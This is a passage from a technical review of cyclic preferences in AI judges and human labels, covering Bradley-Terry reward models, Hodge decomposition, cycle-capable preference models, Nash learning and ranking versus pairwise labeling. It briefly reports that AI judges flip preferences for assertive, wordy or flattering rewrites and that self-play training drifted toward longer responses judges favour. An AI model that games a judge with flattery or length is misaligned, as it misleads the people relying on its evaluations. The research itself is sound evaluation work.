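| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback samples | 7.6% |
| | Llama-3-8B | Same | 10.8% |

The rows use different units. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't create a cycle. Leaving these triples out raises the cycle rate. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 33 per cent of the remaining triples, compared with 25 per cent of all triples.

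The two rows for summaries come from the same labels. Each document has eight summaries, which make 56 triples, and any of these can form a cycle. Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest rate, with cycles in 0.8 per cent of triples. If those cycles were spread at random, about 36 per cent of documents would contain at least one, and 33 per cent did. For fluency, the same judge's labels contained a cycle in 67 per cent of documents.

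Mistral-Small's cycles were more concentrated. Of its triples, 4.1 per cent were cyclic. If these were spread at random, about 90 per cent of documents would have a cycle, but only half did. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, so Mistral-Small's labels there were no more consistent than coin tosses, which would produce 14 cyclic triples on average. Eight items allow at most 20 cyclic triples, so Kendall and Smith's ζ for that document was 0.15.

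Cycles are more common when the responses are close in quality. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo had a cycle rate of 4.0 per cent when judging responses from three models of clearly different strength, and 8.5 per cent when the three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed between 21 and 23 per cent, near the coin-toss rate, whichever models it compared. Its choices depended heavily on the order of the responses, and swapping the order within each pair reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96 per cent of instructions.

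The order in which the responses are shown explains only part of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results produced 17 to 44 per cent fewer cycles than showing the responses in a random order. Some cycles remained even on instructions where no preference depended on the order. Xu and colleagues also found that adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt reduced cycles slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing ties increased them.

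A low cycle rate doesn't make a judge more accurate. The three judges in Jahan and colleagues' study each matched human preferences between 68 and 69 per cent of the time, although Gemini's cycle rate was three times GPT-4o's.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Cycles on individual instructions can disappear when results are averaged. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models in pairs and found no cycle in the average win rates. But the rankings depended on which model was the baseline. When they used each model as the baseline in turn, only 20 per cent of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings put 61 per cent of models in the same place.

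The order can change with the baseline because strong stochastic transitivity fails, as with the snacks described earlier, and because of any sampling error. If strong transitivity held, every baseline would give the same order apart from ties. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo is therefore ahead of GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but the two are level when either of them is the baseline.

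Xu and colleagues then compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. After they corrected for response length, Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, that is four more of the 190 pairs in the human order. The improvement came from using more opponents, since Bradley-Terry scores can't represent intransitivity.

### Scores, pairs and lists

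Xu and colleagues suggest that turning separate scores for each response into pairwise preferences might create new cycles. But this could happen only if the judge scored a response again for each comparison and gave it different scores.

Marking responses separately produces more ties than comparing them directly. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges two responses that followed the instructions equally well and asked them to consider only instruction-following. The judges gave both responses the same mark in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons. A judge that has to choose between equally good responses will produce cycles even if it has no real preference.

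Direct comparisons were also easier to manipulate than marks. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in MT-Bench pairs to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35 per cent of pairwise preferences and 9 per cent of those based on marks. A bias towards such styles, like the formatting bonus described earlier, causes no cycles if it is the same in every comparison.

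Whether direct comparisons or separate marks are more accurate depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the better response on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, in up to 90.5 per cent of cases with direct comparisons and 88.0 per cent with separate marks. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate marks, at 79.3 per cent compared with 74.2 per cent for direct comparisons.

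Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rank all six MT-Bench responses at once. The rankings matched unanimous human labels 86.8 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o's separate pairwise comparisons did. Comparing all 15 pairs in both orders takes 30 prompts, while ranking the six responses takes one. In another version, GPT-4o wrote down all its pairwise preferences before ranking the responses. Those preferences were right 80.8 per cent of the time, and the ranking 83.7 per cent. Ranking the responses may have corrected some mistakes, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the preferences contained cycles.

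### Testing the noise explanation

Several of these results fit the view that cycles are mostly random error. Cycles are more common when the responses are similar or the judge is weaker, and they disappear in averages over many instructions. Most of the AI judges' cycle rates are also below 16 per cent, the rate that error alone would produce if judges were as consistent as the ten people who repeated their judgments.

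Gupta and Kumar describe the cycles in their data both as sparse noise and as something other than random noise. Their evidence for noise is that removing the cycles did not help. They reversed the fewest labels needed to break every cycle, then compared each judge's ranking of the eight summarisation systems with the human ranking. Llama's ranking agreed with the human one on one more pair of systems out of 28, GPT-4o-mini's agreed on one fewer, and the other two did not change. But with so few cycles, removing them would make little difference whatever their cause.

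The cycles are concentrated in a minority of documents, which the paper treats as evidence against noise, but random error can also produce this pattern. Some documents have eight summaries of similar quality, which makes mistakes more likely. A single mistake can also create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one label creates six cyclic triples.

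Chawla and colleagues tested a precise version of the noise explanation. It assumes that each item has one score, and that the language model adds fresh random noise to both scores in every comparison and picks the higher total. Such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of it. They ordered 50 items by average win rate and, for every triple with i above j above k, calculated

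shortfall = max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k)

They counted negative values as zero. For the snacks, the shortfall is 0.84 − 0.61 = 0.23, even though there is no cycle.

Sampling error also produces shortfalls. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones, even with the wording and order of presentation held fixed. The excess was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on moral dilemmas.

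This is strong evidence against models in which each item has one score and every comparison has the same kind of noise. It does not quite refute all such models, because the simulation uses average win rates in place of scores, and this approximation works best when the scores are close together.

A person with a single order of preference can still fail the test by making more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Birnbaum's person, who errs on 10, 10 and 30 per cent of trials, chooses the preferred option with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The last is 0.2 below what the strong condition requires, although the person's preferences never change. A cyclic majority would be better evidence against a single order, because one order can't produce it if mistakes occur less than half the time. The cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman described earlier is an example, but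 Chawla and colleagues measured average shortfalls, not how often such cycles occur.

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that the models mix several orderings. To test it, they hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden results, repeating this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single set of scores. It helped most with moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations. They acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they inferred.

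Fitting several orderings to a model's answers does not necessarily mean that the model has several sets of values. City populations have one correct order, but the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B included orderings that disagreed about Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States. Denver was 41st in the main ordering and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41 per cent. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8 per cent violated the strong condition, compared with 5.7 per cent of all triples. The model seems to be persistently confused about Denver, rather than expressing a preference or making independent random errors in each comparison.

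The existing evidence therefore doesn't give the share of cycles that noise causes. It shows that equal noise around a single score is too simple for the language models tested, but each kind of evidence leaves other explanations open:

| Observation | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong condition fails by more than sampling error | One score per item with equal noise | One order with more mistakes on some pairs |
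| Majority of repeated answers is cyclic | One order with mistakes less than half the time | Several orders at different times |
| The three probabilities around a loop sum to more than 2 | Several orders without mistakes | One or more orders with uneven mistakes |
| One person repeats the same cycle more often than measured error rates predict | Consistent orders with independent mistakes | A cyclic preference |

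For human raters, the last of these is the most informative. Researchers could apply Birnbaum's test to model responses by having the same person judge every pair twice. If each judgement matches the rater's true preference 80 per cent of the time, a rater with a consistent order gives the same cycle twice in 1.7 per cent of triples, and a rater with a cyclic preference does so in 26 per cent.

The study would have to be fairly large. If one triple in 20 were truly cyclic, the share of repeated cycles would rise only from 1.7 to about 3.0 per cent. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent probability would take roughly 850 triples, or 5,100 labels, even if the researchers already knew the error rate. A second session some days later would identify raters who had switched from one consistent ranking to another. Giving the same triples to several raters would show whether the majority's preferences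 are cyclic when each rater's own preferences are not.

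## What reward models learn from cyclic labels

A reward model gives each response a single score, so when the labels form a cycle, training can only find the scores that come closest to fitting them. These scores can hide the cycle or favour a response for reasons unrelated to raters' opinions of it. Researchers have built models that can represent cycles, but training a language model with one of these requires a different training goal, since there may be no best response.

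### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time each, and that every pair has the same number of labels. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for A, B and C are then equal. The best fit must predict as many wins for each response as there are in the data. Each response here wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one opponent and 1/3 with the other, and only equal scores predict that all three win half of their comparisons overall.

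With equal scores, the predicted probability is 1/2 for every pair, so the average loss is −log(1/2) = 0.693. A model that could predict 2/3 for every pair would reach

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637

More labels, a larger network or a listwise loss can't close this gap.

The scores alone don't distinguish this cycle from three equally good responses. Training a language model on these scores doesn't favor any of the three, and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model keeps it producing them in the same proportions as before training.

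The scores also depend on how many labels the developer collects for each pair. If the developer collects twice as many labels comparing A with B, and preferences stay the same, A wins 56 per cent of its comparisons, C 50 per cent and B 44 per cent. The best-fitting scores become 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The model then predicts that A beats C 53 per cent of the time, although C beats A two times in three. Doubling the labels for B and C gives the order B, A, C, and doubling those for C and A gives C, B, A.

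### Separating scores from loops

Bradley-Terry scores can match the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. In the cycle above, each of the three log-odds is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so they sum to about 2.08.

When the condition fails, the log-odds can still be split into a part that scores can reproduce and a circular part that they can't. This is the Hodge decomposition, which Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye applied to rankings in 2011. Ranking items by the score part is called HodgeRank. For three equally sampled pairs, the calculation has three steps:

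1. Add up the log-odds around the loop.
2. Divide the sum by three. This is the circular part, and it is the same for every pair.
3. Subtract it from each pair's log-odds. What remains sums to zero, so scores can reproduce it.

The table applies this to the earlier example of uneven attention, in which raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 88 per cent and A over C 60 per cent.

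| Pair | Log-odds | Circular part | Score part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| C over A | −0.40 | 0.67 | −1.07 |

The score part places B above A, although most raters prefer A to B and there is no majority cycle. Xing proves that Bradley-Terry training approximately recovers this score part when preferences are weak. At the preference strength shown here, the exact fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the order is still wrong. B comes first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

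One measure of the circular part's size is its share of the squared log-odds. The share is 100 per cent for the two-thirds cycle and 31 per cent for the table. Xing found a share of 4.2 per cent in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and more than 3.5 per cent only one time in 20.

The circular part of these votes is therefore probably real, but it is small. Using the best single scores loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after a correction for noise, compared with 0.082 bits for the two-thirds cycle. The figures for these votes describe whole language models, averaged over many prompts. Cycles on individual prompts can disappear in such averages, as they did in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, so the loss for single responses could be much larger.

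### When the majority's favourite comes first

If every pair has the same number of labels, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their total share of wins, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

The Borda count can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But red has the most wins, with seven to blue's six and green's two, because everyone prefers red to green. A reward model trained on all 15 comparisons would put red first.

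*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that if exactly one person labels each pair and no pair is left out, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, because it has more wins than any other. If the labels form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it. Xiao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since developers rarely pay for several labels per pair.

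However, the result is about the collected labels, and with one label per pair the "majority" is a single person. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the group of five labels each pair of colours. There are three possible outcomes:

- Red wins both its comparisons, with a probability of 40 per cent.
- Blue wins both its comparisons, with a probability of 36 per cent.
- The labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal, with a probability of 24 per cent.

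The group's favourite therefore comes first less often than red does. A real reward model also uses the same weights for every prompt. If it treats similar comparisons alike, it in effect averages over many raters, so it probably ranks by Borda count again.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who do collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair before training. The scores then rank responses by how many opponents each one beats, which is called the Copeland rule. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. The drawback is that a five-to-nothing win counts the same as a three-to-two win. A three-way majority cycle still produces equal scores.

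### Models that can represent cycles

The simplest way to allow for cycles is to show a model both responses at once and train it to predict which one a rater would choose. Such a pair-input model doesn't need a score for each response, so it can predict a cycle. But it needs a separate prediction for every pair, so comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, whereas a reward model only has to compute 100 scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the order of the two responses also affects the result, even if developers shuffle the order during training.

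Their General Preference Model avoids both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

λ (x_i y_j − y_i x_j)

where λ is a positive number that the model computes from the prompt. Swapping i and j changes only the sign, so the order of the responses can't matter. In matrix form, the expression is λ times the inner product of R v_i and v_j, where v_i and v_j are the two vectors and R is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R is skew-symmetric, which means that flipping it across its diagonal reverses its sign.

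If the vectors have length 1, they are points on a circle, and the log-odds are λ times the sine of the angle from i to j, measured anticlockwise. Each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Rock, paper, scissors fits on the circle like this:

| Response | Angle | Vector | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) | Scissors |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | Paper |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | Rock |

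For rock against scissors, the expression gives λ × (1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5)) = 0.87λ, and it gives the same value for the other two wins. With λ = 0.8, each winner has log-odds of 0.69 and wins two thirds of the time. The model therefore reproduces the cycle exactly, with a loss of 0.637, which is lower than any set of scores can achieve.

Bradley-Terry is a special case in which every response has a vector of the form (r, 1), with no limit on the vector's length, so the log-odds are λ(r_i − r_j). Vectors with more entries can represent more complicated patterns, and Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k entries per response are enough to represent any set of pairwise log-odds among k responses.

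The two-number version on the circle can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. A response beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle can't all fit in one half-circle. Huang and colleagues prove this and show that four numbers per response solve the problem. They also claim that for vectors of any fixed dimension, some cycles can't be represented together with a response that beats every member. But their proof assumes that the cycle's vectors are already fixed, and their own four-number construction works for a cycle of any length.

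Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

log-odds = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic term

Suppose rock, paper and scissors keep their vectors and each have a score of 0, and a fourth response has a score of 2. With λ = 0.8, the cyclic term always lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The fourth response therefore has log-odds of at least 1.2 against each of the others and beats each of them at least 77 per cent of the time.

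The hybrid resembles the Hodge decomposition, but it would separate the two parts cleanly only if the vectors averaged to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the cyclic term may have absorbed some ordinary differences in quality.

### Accuracy on test data

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their General Preference Model could learn cycles, using data based on UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They built the cycles themselves by switching criteria between pairs. For example, they might label A as better than B for honesty, and B as better than C for helpfulness. Their model got 100 per cent of these labels right, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50 and 63 per cent.

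This shows that the model can learn a cycle when there is one, but not how often raters' overall preferences are cyclic. The paper compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but a better comparison is 67 per cent, because distinct scores can correctly order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle. Three of the four Bradley-Terry models came within about five points of that limit.

The General Preference Model also scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, with 82.3 per cent against 74.9 per cent when both were built on Gemma-2B, a small language model. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6 per cent. Cycles are unlikely to explain these gains, because each RewardBench item compares one better response with one worse response, so a single score per response could in principle get every item right. The extra numbers per response may have made the model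 easier to train.

The advantage was much smaller when Huang and colleagues trained all the models themselves and tested them on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark that mostly asks for the best of four responses:

| Model | Numbers per response | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 2 | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 4 | 56.4% | 69.7% |
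| Hybrid | 2 + 1 | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid | 4 + 1 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The hybrid had the highest average on both language models, but its lead was small, and the paper gives no margin of error for these figures. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components of the hybrid, the average changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. One of these reduced versions scored 71.3 per cent on Llama, higher than any complete version.

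They emphasize the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct. On Llama, the hybrid scored 74.5 per cent and Bradley-Terry scored 73.5 per cent. All the percentages in this category match whole numbers out of 102, so the difference appears to be a single test item.

### Choosing responses when none beats all the others

Ordinary RLHF trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses. If preferences are cyclic, every response loses to some other response, so there is no obvious response to train toward. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats training as a game between two language models. Each produces a response, and a preference model gives the probability that one beats the other. The aim is to find a language model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. An opponent can always copy that model,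 so the best it can guarantee is to win half the time.

In rock, paper, scissors, the solution is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose again that each winner wins with a probability of 2/3. Against any single option, the equal mixture wins

(1/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/3) = 1/2

Suppose that in a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors, the usual winning move wins only two thirds of the time, and a tie counts as half a win. A player who always chooses rock then wins a third of the time against paper. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, wins 46 per cent of the time against paper. Game theorists call such a random choice a mixed strategy. A language model can follow one by sampling its responses at a temperature above 0.

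If one response beats every other, Nash learning without a drift penalty always chooses it. It would choose blue in the example with five people, whereas Bradley-Terry training chooses red.

The two methods can also give different results on a cycle. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent. A has the highest average win rate, so Bradley-Terry training gives it the highest score. The Nash solution produces C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth of the time each. C is a fairly safe choice because only B beats it more than half the time, and an opponent who plays B risks meeting A, which beats B 90 per cent of the time.

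*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* criticises Nash learning as too pessimistic because it prepares for an opponent that exploits every weakness, and a user asking a question has no such opponent. The paper instead proposes starting with one response and repeatedly replacing it with another. At each step, the chance of moving to a response is proportional to how often the original language model produces it, multiplied by the odds that raters prefer it to the current one. After many steps, the share of time spent on each response stabilises, and these shares become the training target.

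The table compares the methods on the last example, assuming the original language model produces all three responses equally often. In the rows with a penalty, the penalty has weight 1 and the Nash payoffs are log-odds.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores, with penalty | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Nash learning, with penalty | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |
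| Bradley-Terry scores, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% |

With the penalty, the three methods give fairly similar results, and all produce A most often. The choice of method matters much more when the penalty is weak. The Markov chain paper also proves that all three agree exactly when scores fit the log-odds perfectly. When the circular part is small, Nash learning and the Markov chain correct the result from scores in nearly the same way, and most of the correction happens in the first two rounds of training.

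### Training by self-play

In practice, developers look for the Nash solution by training a language model on comparisons among its own responses. Huang and colleagues did this in three rounds. In each round, the language model wrote five responses to every prompt, and a preference model estimated each response's average win rate against the five. Training then made responses with high win rates more likely.

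Within a round, the average win rate works as an ordinary reward. Cycles matter only because the opponent changes between rounds. If the language model mostly produces rock, paper has the highest win rate, and once paper becomes common, scissors has the highest. The language model can therefore keep going around the cycle, and the mathematical guarantee applies to the average over all rounds. Three rounds may be too few for that average to get close to the solution.

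Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B by self-play and compared its responses with GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval. The General Preference Model led to higher win rates than Bradley-Terry but also to longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour. These are the results after the third round of their own training method, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in tokens |
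|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General Preference Model, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

An older self-play method showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may favour thorough answers that cover several aspects of a question, and that the length adjustment may penalise such answers. Alternatively, their model may have learned a stronger preference for length.

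On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Huang and colleagues report a win rate of 46.8 per cent with the hybrid, compared with 40.9 per cent with Bradley-Terry and 42.1 per cent with the General Preference Model. But the hybrid also used a different training schedule. Over the three rounds, the weight on the scores fell from 2 to 1.71 and then 1.58, while the weight on the cyclic term rose from 0 to 0.29 and then 0.42.

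In a separate test on AlpacaEval, this schedule reached a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9 per cent. The win rate was 40.6 per cent when both parts had a constant weight of 1, and 38.7 per cent with the reverse schedule, which began with the cyclic term alone. Emphasising the scores more strongly did not always help. A schedule that started with a weight of 3 on the scores and −1 on the cyclic term reached only 40.2 per cent. These tests don't show how much the cyclic term contributed, because none of them used the hybrid's scores without it.

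### The case for a single score

Computing power is a strong reason to avoid pair-input models but a weak reason to avoid the General Preference Model and the hybrid, which process each response only once. Their main disadvantage is that they don't give each response a score to sort by. A developer who wants the best of 100 responses has to choose a set of opponents and average each response's win rates against them. This average is itself a single score, which depends on the opponents chosen.

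There is little evidence so far that single scores lose enough information about raters' preferences to make them a poor choice. The circular part of the Chatbot Arena votes is small, and models that can represent cycles have predicted preferences only slightly better on RewardBench 2. Neither result settles the question, because the Arena result averages over many prompts and RewardBench 2 doesn't measure cycles.

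Many cycles come from mistakes or from the order in which raters saw the responses, and a model that can represent cycles may learn these along with real preferences. Xing showed that choices alone can't separate a response's true value from the effects of attention, so even a model that predicts every choice correctly could reward attractive formatting over accuracy.

A single score is hardest to justify when large groups of raters have stable but conflicting preferences that form a majority cycle, because the scores then depend on which pairs the developer sampled. Nash learning can produce a mixture of answers, but each user still receives one drawn at random, which may be the one that user likes least.

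## How one ranking becomes many pairwise labels

Splitting a ranking into pairs produces many labels that can't contradict one another, because they all come from the same list. For the same reason, one misplaced response can make several of them wrong.

### Counting the implied pairs

Thurstone, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, uses the ranking B, D, A, C as an example. It implies six labels:

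- B over D, B over A and B over C
- D over A and D over C
- A over C

Three of these compare neighbours (B over D, D over A, A over C), and the other three follow by transitivity. A ranking of K responses has K − 1 neighbouring pairs out of K(K−1)/2. With nine responses, 8 of the 36 pairs are neighbours, and the other 28 follow by transitivity. The neighbouring comparisons are enough to specify a ranking, but finding that ranking can take more comparisons. Sorting four items can require five, and sorting nine can require 19.

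A ranking of four responses produces six pairwise labels. Six labels can form 64 patterns, but only 24 of them are rankings. Of the other 40, 16 contain one cyclic triple and 24 contain two, and asking for a ranking rules them all out, whatever the rater prefers. With nine responses, the 36 labels could form about 69 billion patterns, of which only 362,880 are rankings. A ranking of nine therefore carries at most as much information as about 18.5 yes-or-no answers, even though it produces 36 labels.

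Kendall (1954), in *Further contributions to the theory of paired comparisons*, calls paired comparison more general than ranking, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C has automatically ranked A above C. People who weigh several factors at once may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Kendall writes that one reason for using pairs is "to give such effects a chance to show themselves".

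When a rater with cyclic preferences ranks responses, the ranking may depend on which ones the rater compares first. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds the list by comparing each new response with the one at the bottom. If the rater starts with A and B, A goes first, C loses to B, and the ranking is A, B, C. Starting with B and C gives B, C, A, and starting with C and A gives C, A, B. In each case the rater never compares the first and last responses, and the label inferred for that pair by transitivity is the opposite of what the rater would have chosen.

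### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, but the rater overlooks A's strengths and submits B, C, D, A. This one mistake reverses three of the six labels, those comparing A with B, C and D. Ranking a single response m places from its correct position reverses m labels. If the best of nine responses is ranked last, 8 of the 36 labels are wrong.

Separate comparisons rarely go wrong in such numbers if the mistakes are independent. A rater who gets each pair right 90 per cent of the time makes three or more mistakes in only 1.6 per cent of sets of six. Some of those mistakes also leave a trace:

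| Mistake, if the true order is A, B, C, D | Wrong labels | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking with two neighbours swapped | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking with A placed last | 3 | 0 |
| Separate pairs, one neighbouring pair wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Separate pairs, only A and C wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Separate pairs, only A and D wrong | 1 | 2 |

When pairs are labeled separately, three of the six possible single mistakes produce a cycle, so the developer can see that something is wrong. Labels derived from a ranking never form a cycle, so their coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 even when half of them are wrong.

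The developer needs a second opinion to catch a misplaced response. The annotators for *EditScore* (2025), a reward model for image editing, worked in pairs to rank images and discussed their judgments as they went. Strict agreement on consistency, one of the three criteria, rose from 83 per cent for people working alone to 95 per cent for pairs. The paper attributes this increase to annotators catching each other's oversights.

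### InstructGPT's rankings

InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is still the best-documented use of rankings in RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt to collect comparisons faster. Labelers first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then sorted all the responses from best to worst. They may have sorted partly by their own scores, which would have removed some inconsistency before the ranking began.

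The training set had 33,207 prompts, which give between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed, depending on the lengths of the lists. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. In a list of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data could use it for eight separate updates.

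Their solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log P(preferred response over the other)

This stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out labels. It also reduced computation, because the model scores each response once and reuses that score in every pair that includes it. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so scoring each pair separately would take 72 scores instead of nine. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 pairs.

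Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight. Lambert points out that without it, prompts with more responses would dominate. A list of nine responses would count six times as much as a list of four. Averaging also limits the damage from a bad ranking to one prompt's share of the loss, although with four responses, a misplaced favourite can still make half of that prompt's pairwise labels wrong.

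This comparison is between two ways of training on the same rankings, so it doesn't show how either would perform against training on separately labeled pairs or training with a listwise loss.

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If they had labeled pairs separately and all their disagreement came from independent, equally likely mistakes, about 14 per cent of triples would have been cyclic, an inconsistency that doesn't appear in the rankings because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

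### What developers collect now

Published accounts of more recent human labeling mostly describe labelers comparing two responses on a graded scale. Lambert warns that companies disclose little about their labeling, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

*Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere's annotators rate each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then compare them on a five-point scale. Cohere uses these labels to compare models. A graded comparison records how strong a preference is, which a ranking does not. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments when testing models, because people repeated these more reliably. Llama 2's developers designed the loss to require a larger score gap for a stronger preference, but Lambert notes that they dropped this for Llama 3 after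 seeing diminishing gains.

AI judges are cheap enough to compare every pair of responses, but developers may still convert the results into a ranking. In *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, language models compare all pairs of responses to a prompt. The developers then compute an overall score for each response and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. This removes any cycles, so finding them requires the original comparisons.

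### Ranking against paired comparison

Psychologists compared rankings with pairwise comparisons long before language models. In Hevner's *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, 370 people ranked 20 samples of handwriting and also compared all 190 pairs. The scales built from the two sets of answers were practically the same, except that one was about 18 per cent more spread out. A third method, sorting samples into 11 piles by quality, gave a noticeably different scale. Barrett's *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons* found an average correlation of 0.987 between the group orders from ranking and from pairs. Its materials were weights, handwriting and statements that people believed to varying degrees.

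These results concern averages over many people, in which one person's cycles can cancel out. Hevner's data provide slight evidence that rankings and direct comparisons differ. A single scale reproduced the proportions from rankings with an average error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for direct comparisons. People may have judged more carefully when they could see all the samples at once, or the ranking format may simply have removed answers that no scale could fit.

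Ock, Yi and colleagues, in *How Many Alternatives Can Be Ranked?*, asked 300 people to make 15 paired comparisons between descriptions of health problems, and to rank six lists, two each of three, four and five descriptions. The pairs implied by each person's rankings matched their direct choices 82.8 per cent of the time. Random error could explain all of the mismatch. If people make mistakes independently on just under 10 per cent of pairs in both formats, their answers match at that rate even when their preferences never change. Without a group that answered the same pairs twice, the effect of the format can't be separated from ordinary inconsistency.

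The same study recommends lists of five. Estimates from these lists correlated at 0.893 with estimates from direct pairs, compared with 0.852 for lists of four and 0.789 for lists of three. But each person ranked two lists of each length, so the lists of five produced 20 pairs per person and the lists of three only six. The extra pairs would have improved the estimates even if people ranked lists of every length equally well.

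### Ratings against choices

The disagreement looks larger when one of the formats is a rating. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, independently, choices between two responses, which it calls "rankings". It then converted the ratings into preferences, which differed from the direct choices in 59 per cent of 500 human comparisons and 58 per cent of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

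Most of the mismatch comes from ties:

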